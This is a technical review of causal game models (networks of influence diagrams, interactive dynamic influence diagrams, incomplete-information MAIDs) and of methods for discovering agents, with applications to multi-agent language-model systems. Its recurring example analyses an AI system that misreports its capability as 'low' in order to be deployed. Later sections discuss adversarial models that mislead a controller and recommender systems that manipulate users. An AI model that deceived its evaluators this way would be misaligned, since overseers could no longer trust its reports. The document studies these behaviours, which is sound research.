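According to *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Roger Myerson showed that changing the payoffs can convert a finite game with inconsistent beliefs into a game with a common prior. For example, an agent that assigns probability 1/5 to a prize worth 1 has the same expected payoff as one that assigns probability 1/10 to a prize worth 2. But the converted game misrepresents the agent's reasons, so it can't show what would happen if somebody corrected the agent's belief.

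Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial. Antos and Pfeffer say that representing a real system faithfully sometimes requires dropping the assumption, which makes equilibria harder to compute. Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that beliefs consistent with a common prior have measure zero among all possible systems of beliefs. Such beliefs may still be common in practice, since agents that learned from the same data may share a prior.

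### Networks of influence diagrams

Ya'akov Gal and Avi Pfeffer developed networks of influence diagrams (NIDs). A NID is a graph whose nodes, called blocks, are MAIDs that each represent one model of the game. For each decision in a block, "Mod" variables give the probabilities that each agent assigns to the blocks the decision-maker may be using to choose. If the decision is a chance variable in the block being used, the decision-maker follows a fixed policy.

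The evaluation example needs two blocks, one for the true game and one for the capability test. In the true block, the Mod variables show that the system's report comes from the capability block. The network then gives two policies for the system in the true game. The system's best response is to be honest, but it actually plays an equilibrium policy from the capability block.

In one equilibrium in that block, the system always reports "low" and the human deploys any system that does so. Nine systems in ten have low capability, so the human's expected utility from deploying is 9/10 − 5/10 = 2/5. If more than one in six had high capability, the human would do better to reject them all.

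A NID can represent beliefs about beliefs to any finite depth by adding a block for each further model, and it can represent an infinite chain with a cycle of blocks. The only forbidden cycles are those in which a single agent models itself at every step. One can convert a NID into an ordinary MAID whose size is at most the size of a block multiplied by the number of blocks and the number of agents. The representation therefore stays fairly small, although solving it may still be hard. An explicit table of Harsanyi's types can be exponentially larger, because each type of each agent needs a joint distribution over all the other agents' types.

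Foxabbott and colleagues describe NIDs as assuming a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer explicitly allow agents without one. In their baseball example, Bob knows that a runner is slow, but thinks there is a 4/5 chance that Alice, the other team's manager, believes the runner is fast. Alice should tell a fast runner to steal a base and a slow one to stay put. Bob can call a "pitch out", which makes it easier to catch a stealing runner but is costly if nobody runs. With Alice's team ahead, Bob expects 18.8 from calling it and 3.2 from not calling it. He should therefore call it, even though Alice actually knows that the runner is slow and nobody will run. (The paper has Bob making the opposite choice, which doesn't follow from its payoffs.)

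### Interactive dynamic influence diagrams

*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) studies interactive dynamic influence diagrams (I-DIDs), which represent a game from one agent's point of view over several time steps. An I-DID treats the other agent's decision as a chance variable. Its probabilities come from a "model node", which lists possible models of that agent. A level-2 diagram contains level-1 models, which contain level-0 models. A level-0 model is an ordinary influence diagram or a fixed distribution over actions. The solution is the agent's best response to its own beliefs, not an equilibrium.

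Suppose the system under evaluation assigns probability x to the possibility that the human can see its capability and deploys only honest systems. With probability 1 − x, it expects the human to deploy it only after a "low" report. If its capability is high, it expects to be deployed with probability x if it tells the truth and 1 − x if it lies, so it should lie if x is below 1/2. If it lies and the human rejects it, it can infer that the human saw its capability, and be honest next time. An I-DID includes such updates, whereas Zeng and Doshi describe MAIDs and NIDs as focusing on single interactions.

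The computation grows quickly because the other agent is also learning. If the model node lists M models of an agent with A actions and O possible observations, it may need M × A × O models at the next step. In Zeng and Doshi's example, two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other gold. An agent can open a door or listen. After each action, it hears a growl from the left or right, along with a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence, so there are six possible observations. Even if a model always prescribes a single action, it can turn into six models after one step and 7,776 after five. At higher levels, each of these models contains its own growing list of models. Zeng and Doshi consider exact solutions infeasible for all but simple problems.

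They reduce the number of models, without changing the solution, by keeping one from each group that predicts the same behaviour. To save more time, they skip solving models whose beliefs are close to those of a model already solved. With this approximation, their method was about ten times as fast as an earlier clustering method, with a comparable loss of quality. They can also group models that prescribe the same action at the current step. This leaves at most one group for each of the other agent's actions, but it may change the solution.

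### Incomplete-information MAIDs

Foxabbott and colleagues define an incomplete-information MAID (II-MAID) as a set of agents, a set of "subjective MAIDs", and the member of that set that describes reality. Each subjective MAID consists of an ordinary MAID and, for each agent, a probability distribution over the set of subjective MAIDs. Agents must know their own beliefs, so each agent gives positive probability only to subjective MAIDs in which it has those same beliefs. An ordinary MAID is the special case where every agent is certain of the true MAID.

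The evaluation example needs only two subjective MAIDs:

| Subjective MAID | Game | Human is certain of | System is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
| S^H (reality) | Honesty test | S^H | S^A |
| S^A | Capability test | S^A | S^A |

These two rows describe beliefs of every depth. For example, to find what the human thinks the system thinks the human believes, we start at S^H and follow the human's entry to S^H, the system's entry to S^A, and the human's entry to S^A, which gives the capability test as the answer.

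Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs can represent the same situations as game trees without a common prior, provided each agent knows its own beliefs. Converting between the two preserves the payoffs that agents expect. A finite II-MAID in which all agents have perfect recall therefore has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies.

However, they argue that these equilibria are unrealistic. The real human is certain that this isn't a capability test, so the human's choice in such a test doesn't affect the payoff the human expects. An equilibrium can therefore have the human deploy at random in a test. But the system thinks the human believes this is a capability test, so it has no reason to expect a rational evaluator to act at random.

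This freedom leaves the system's behaviour undetermined. If the human's policy for the capability test is to deploy after "low", the system always reports "low", and if the policy is to deploy after "high", it always reports "high". If the human ignores the report, any reporting policy is a best response.

A natural remedy is to require best responses in every subjective MAID. NID equilibria already require this in every block. So does the Bayesian equilibrium that Foxabbott and colleagues define for game trees, but they don't extend it to II-MAIDs. The requirement rules out tossing a coin when all systems report "low", because that gives the human 1/5 instead of 2/5. But it still allows an equilibrium in which all systems report "high" and the human deploys them. Since no system reports "low" in this equilibrium, the human can still plan to reject any that does.

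### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit the depth of beliefs. At depth 0, every agent except one has a fixed policy, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary decision problem. An agent at a higher depth has beliefs only about shallower models. The solution method starts at depth 0, replaces each agent's beliefs with its best response, and works up to the actual game. If a model contains several decisions, the method solves the last ones first.

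They give the evaluation example a depth of 3 by assuming that the system thinks the human expects honest reports:

| Step | Agent | What it expects | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | System, as it thinks the human sees it | Not modelled | Report honestly |
| 1 | Human, as the system sees them | Honest reports | Deploy after "low" |
| 2 | System | Deployment after "low" | Always report "low" |
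| 3 | Human | "Low" from every system | Deploy only if the report is true |

The system is certain that it will be deployed and expects a payoff of 1. But the human rejects it whenever its capability is high, so its true expected payoff is 4/5 and the human's is 9/10. Each would get 1 if the system knew the true game.

Step 3 would give the same policy whatever the human expected, because the human sees both the capability and the report. The system's decision therefore isn't strategically relevant to the human's. Only the system's policy depends on the levels below it.

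The method also assumes "open-mindedness", meaning that an agent never observes something that is impossible in every model it considers possible. The printed formula also mishandles ordinary evidence, because it discards models where the observation can't occur but doesn't reweight the others. Suppose a system thinks it is equally likely to be in a test or in real use, and sees a cue that appears in nine tests out of ten but only one real use out of ten. The probability of a test should rise to 9/10, but the formula leaves it at 1/2. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability of the observation in that model would correct this.

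The table compares how the three representations handle the evaluation:

| | NID | I-DID | II-MAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Two linked blocks | One agent's diagram, with models of the other | Two subjective MAIDs |
| Depth of beliefs | Finite or infinite | Finite | Finite or infinite |
| Solution | Equilibrium in every block | One agent's best response | Nash equilibrium, or recursive best response at finite depth |
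| System's report | Several equilibria, including always "low" and always "high" | Always "low", if level 0 is honest | Any policy under Nash; always "low" under recursion from an honest start |
| Main cost | Solving a larger MAID | Models multiply at each time step | Recursion solves a decision problem for each set of beliefs at each level |

### The lowest level and the effect of depth

Nothing in the recursive method determines the policy at the bottom. Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that honesty may be the default expectation, but other starting points lead to very different results:

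| Assumed reports at the bottom | Imagined human deploys after | System reports | Actual chance of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Low" | Always "low" | 9/10 |
| Opposite of the truth | "High" | Always "high" | 1/10 |
| Coin toss | Either report | Anything | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Honesty is the most plausible of the three, since people usually begin by taking words at face value. But the prediction then depends on that convention as well as on the agents' rationality. Foxabbott and colleagues also seem to go too far in claiming that their solution respects common knowledge of rationality, because in their own example the system thinks the human doesn't believe the system maximises utility.

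Adding levels doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the imagined human expects every system to report "low", as the system does at step 2. They would deploy after "low", but the model doesn't determine how they would respond to "high", because they never expect to see it. If they would reject the system after "high", it should still always report "low", and the prediction is stable. If they would deploy it anyway, the system has no reason to prefer either report.

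In the river game without a sensor, the prediction never settles because the best responses cycle. If the factory has a pure policy at the lowest level, the predictions repeat every four levels and never approach the mixed equilibrium. With a perfect sensor, the agency inspects exactly when there is dumping, whatever it expects, so the factory treats its waste at every higher level. More generally, the starting policy stops mattering after enough levels if all levels contain the same game, the game's relevance graph has no cycle, and every best choice is unique.

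When agents interact repeatedly, one can estimate their depth of reasoning from their behaviour. Gal and Pfeffer tried this with rock-paper-scissors, where best responses also form a cycle. Their program allowed for three possibilities during play. The opponent's next move might match a simple prediction, or the opponent might be reasoning two or four steps beyond that prediction. The program estimated the probability of each possibility as the game went on. It played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of ten leading programs from an earlier competition, and won every match. However, Gal and Pfeffer limited the opponents to the last 100 rounds of history, and stopped one of them from returning to equilibrium play when it was losing. No policy can gain an advantage on average against an opponent that always plays the equilibrium.

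A single evaluation provides no such history, so the modeller must choose the lowest level from what they know about the agents. According to *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models* (2022), most research on modelling other agents still relies on hand-built models based on such knowledge.

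## From a real system to a causal game

Every game so far came with a list of agents, decisions and payoffs. In a real system, somebody has to work out which parts are agents, what they want and which arrows to draw. *Discovering Agents* proposes a way to do this by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces an optimal result for anyone who wants less water to flow, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, a system is an agent if assuming it has a goal makes its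 behaviour much shorter to describe. *Discovering Agents* objects that this definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent.

### From experiments to a graph

The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its choice with probability 3/4 and is on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 9/10 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 for reaching it. Going right gives an expected utility of 3/4 × 9/10 + 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.7, and going left gives 0.3.

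If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that learns this will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way. The mouse's decision rule therefore depends on the mechanisms of both X and U. But if the chance of getting cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, because it cares about its position only as a way to get cheese.

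The general procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanism variables, hold everything else fixed and vary one of the pair. Draw an arrow to the other if its distribution changes.
2. Label an arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism "terminal" if it passes two checks. V's mechanism must still respond when the variables that W directly affects stop depending on W. It must no longer respond when the variables that V directly affects stop depending on V.
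3. For each terminal arrow, label W a utility variable and V a decision. Label all remaining variables as chance variables.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

Cutting off W's effects shows whether an agent values W for its own sake or only for those effects. Cutting off V's effects shows whether V's mechanism responds because of them or for some other reason.

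To intervene on a mechanism (a pre-policy intervention), the experimenter makes the same change in every trial and waits for the mouse to adapt. To intervene on an ordinary variable (a post-policy intervention), the experimenter changes it in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning.

### When the procedure is correct

*Discovering Agents* proves that the procedure recovers the true game graph under five assumptions:

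- If we connect each agent's decisions to the utilities of its own that they affect, each connected group contains all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent.
- Agents respond optimally to any change in the mechanisms, in every decision context.
- Agents break ties between equally good rules in a consistent order.
- Only decision rules have incoming terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

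The assumptions about optimal responses and ties can conflict. In the river game without a sensor, the agency is indifferent between all inspection rates in equilibrium, but the rate it must choose to sustain that equilibrium depends on the fine. A fixed order for breaking ties would pick the same rate whatever the fine. The procedure still works because it tests one decision rule at a time with the others held fixed, which doesn't require finding an equilibrium.

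A more practical difficulty is the number of experiments. The mouse example has three variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test, and each test may have to cover many settings of the other variables. Testing one agent also requires fixing the others' decision rules, which a developer can do when the agents are programs but a regulator can rarely do when they are firms.

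### The actor–critic learner

Some reinforcement learning systems have an actor that chooses an action A and a critic that predicts the reward for each possible action. Let Q be the critic's list of predictions. The action affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The actor's utility Y is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, Q(A), and the critic's utility W is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is accurate.

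```
A ───> S ───> R ───> W
A ───> Y ───> W
Q ───> Y
```

Suppose going left gives a reward of 3 and going right gives 8. A well-trained critic predicts 3 and 8, and the actor goes right. The table shows how the actor and the critic each respond to three changes when we hold the other fixed. For the critic's column, we fix the actor's rule so that the actor sometimes goes left and sometimes goes right.

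| Change | Critic | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right swap their effects on the state | Predicts 8 for left and 3 for right | Still goes right |
| Y becomes −Q(A) | Predicts −3 and −8 | Goes left |
| W rewards errors instead of accuracy | Makes inaccurate predictions | Still goes right |

The critic responds to the mechanism of S only while the reward depends on the state, so S is not one of its utilities. Similarly, it responds to changes in Y only while W depends on Y, but the actor responds to them even when W does not depend on Y. Nothing depends on W, so the critic must value W itself. The terminal arrows therefore connect Y to A and W to Q, and the procedure identifies two agents, the actor and the critic.

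A modeller might instead treat the actor as a chance variable because it only follows the critic's advice. The critic would then be the only agent, and no directed path from Q to W would pass through the state or the reward. The single-agent incentive test would therefore imply that the system has no reason to influence either, even though its training is meant to increase the reward. The paper credits Paul Christiano with raising this problem.

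Finding both agents doesn't solve the problem, because neither agent's path to its own utility passes through the state. The actor's only path is A → Y, and the critic's is Q → Y → W. When the effect of actions on the state changes, the critic's rule changes, and the actor responds only by adapting to the new rule. *Discovering Agents* concludes that detecting such joint influence requires a new test for incentives.

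One can also merge the two parts into a single agent with the graph A → S → R, where R is its utility. This graph correctly shows an incentive to influence the state, but it doesn't show how the system can fail. Suppose the critic predicts 3 for left and 0 for right, and the actor always goes left. The actor is choosing the action with the highest prediction, and the critic's prediction for that action is correct. Neither can do better by changing alone, so the system stays in this equilibrium even though going right would give 8. A single agent that maximised the reward would go right.

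### Thermostats and frozen policies

If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

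This may seem odd if the frozen policy is pursuing a goal competently. *Discovering Agents* argues that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That is a good reason to study the process, but it makes the answer depend on where we draw the system's boundary.

Language models make the boundary harder to draw. A model with fixed weights can answer differently if its prompt describes a change in the rules. If we treat the prompt as an observation, the model's decision rule stays the same and the test detects no adaptation. But if we treat the prompt as a way to inform the model of a change in mechanism, its rule for responding to everything else has changed, and it may count as an agent.

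### Missing variables and hidden dependencies

The procedure's labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In the paper's example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out only correctness, the blueprint remains a decision but the thermometer becomes its utility. These are all reasonable descriptions of the same design process. But if the graph contains none of the consequences that the designer cares about, the procedure won't find a decision.

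The procedure can also miss an agent whose decision affects its own utility only through how others adapt. Suppose a town decides where to build a car park, and a shopkeeper decides where to open before seeing the site. The shopkeeper wants to be near the car park, while the town cares only about where the shop is. With the shopkeeper's decision rule fixed, the town's choice doesn't affect its own utility, so the procedure labels that choice a chance variable. The procedure also wrongly merges a person and a robot into a single agent when they share one utility variable.

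A causal game can also be misleading if its chance or utility mechanisms depend on one another. To stop recommender systems from manipulating people's opinions, Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the systems for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. In their graph, the user's later opinion does not affect the predicted clicks, so the system seems to have no incentive to change it. But if developers build the user model from past data, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore the system's policy. *Discovering Agents* concludes that one can trust a graphical analysis of incentives only if decision rules are the only mechanisms with incoming arrows.

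### What observation can and cannot settle

Without experiments, it can be impossible to tell whether something is an agent. In the river game, an analyst who sees inspections on a third of days can't tell a strategic agency from a program that picks those days at random. The inspection rate doesn't determine the payoffs either. In equilibrium, the agency inspects a third of the time whether the factory gets 2 from undetected dumping and −4 if caught, or 10 and −20. If the fine rises by 6, the equilibrium inspection rate falls to 1/6 in the first case and 5/18 in the second.

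Observation can still rule out some graphs. If two firms choose their output simultaneously and randomise independently, a MAID implies that their outputs are independent given everything the firms observed. *Equilibrium Causal Games* considers two agents who each reduce their output by half a unit for every unit the other produces. After accounting for the known inputs, the correlation between their outputs is −0.80. Data like this from the two firms would refute the MAID and show that they respond to each other's actual output or to something missing from the graph.

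*Equilibrium Causal Games* studies systems with this kind of mutual response. Unlike MAIDs, its models allow cycles among the ordinary variables, and most of its results about identifying effects concern linear responses. Suppose firm 1's price is a times firm 2's price plus noise, and firm 2's price is b times firm 1's price plus independent noise, with both prices measured from their averages. An analyst finds that each price has variance 1 and that their correlation is 1/2. These values of a and b fit the data equally well:

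| Effect of firm 2's price on firm 1's (a) | Effect of firm 1's price on firm 2's (b) |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/5 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 |

If a regulator raises firm 2's price by 1, firm 1's price might therefore rise by 1/2, by 1/5 or not at all. If the noise is normally distributed, collecting more observations of the same kind won't determine which. The paper proves that such effects are generically unidentifiable in a group of variables that may all affect one another, with normal noise and no influence from outside the group. In its example with three variables, two stable models have identical covariances, but the same intervention has an effect of 0.218 in one and −1.352 in the other, so even the direction of the effect can't be determined from the covariances.

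Extra information can help identify the firms' responses to each other. If a tax affects only firm 2's costs, its effect on firm 1's price divided by its effect on firm 2's price gives a. Noise that isn't normally distributed can also reveal the responses. The payoffs may help too. If they imply that both firms respond equally, a must be about 0.27 or 3.73, and only the smaller value is stable if the firms keep adjusting to each other.

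The problem is worse if the analyst doesn't know how the measurements relate to the underlying variables. Suppose each firm's price responds to the other's with strength t, and each firm's index is its own price minus t times the other's. Each index then contains only that firm's noise, whatever t is. The paper proves that with unknown sensors and an unknown graph, any stable pattern of linear responses can fit the passive data.

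Pushing prices up or down from outside doesn't solve this, because it leaves the firms' response rules intact. The paper shows that replacing those rules one at a time can solve it. With d agents and an unknown graph, replacing d − 1 rules is enough if the remaining agent directly affects all the others. Otherwise, all d rules have to be replaced. These counts don't include the experiments needed to calibrate the sensors. If the graph is known, fewer replacements may be enough. For example, one is enough for three agents known to form a ring.

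Knowing all the responses isn't enough to answer every question about a game. For example, the paper's result for predicting interventions doesn't cover adding a player or moving to a different equilibrium.

### Applications to systems of several AI agents

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli et al., 2026) describes a working system of language models in terms of a MAID. Several models answer a question over multiple rounds, and a controller decides which of them pass messages to each other and whose answers count at the end. Some models may start arguing for wrong answers partway through. The controller learns from the accuracy of the final answer, using each model's past outputs and those of the models that model received messages from.

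Across five benchmarks, average accuracy was 73% when more than half of the models were adversarial, compared with 56% for the best alternative. When fewer than half were adversarial, the difference was only two percentage points.

These results provide little evidence about the value of MAIDs, because MAIDs appear only in an appendix that reinterprets the finished method. In the appendix's MAID, the communication links and final votes are decisions, the language models' outputs are chance variables, and the task has one utility. It is therefore effectively an influence diagram with a single decision-maker. Fan and colleagues say that Nash equilibrium doesn't apply because the system learns centrally towards a shared goal, and that splitting the game into components is "not so relevant".

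Treating the adversarial models as chance variables suits the experiment, because they follow fixed instructions to mislead. An adversary that learned how the controller assigns trust might give good answers in early rounds and mislead only in the last one. To predict this behaviour, the modeller would have to give the adversary its own decisions and utility.

Liu and colleagues make more use of the theory in their work on steering one learning agent, since they used relevance graphs to choose training methods, but they tested it only in simulated tasks. It is hard to find a stronger case, where somebody derives a causal game from experiments on a working system of several AI agents and then tests its predictions. Such experiments should be easier with AI systems than with firms or people, because a developer can freeze every model except one, change the consequences of that model's actions,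 and retrain it to see whether its policy changes.
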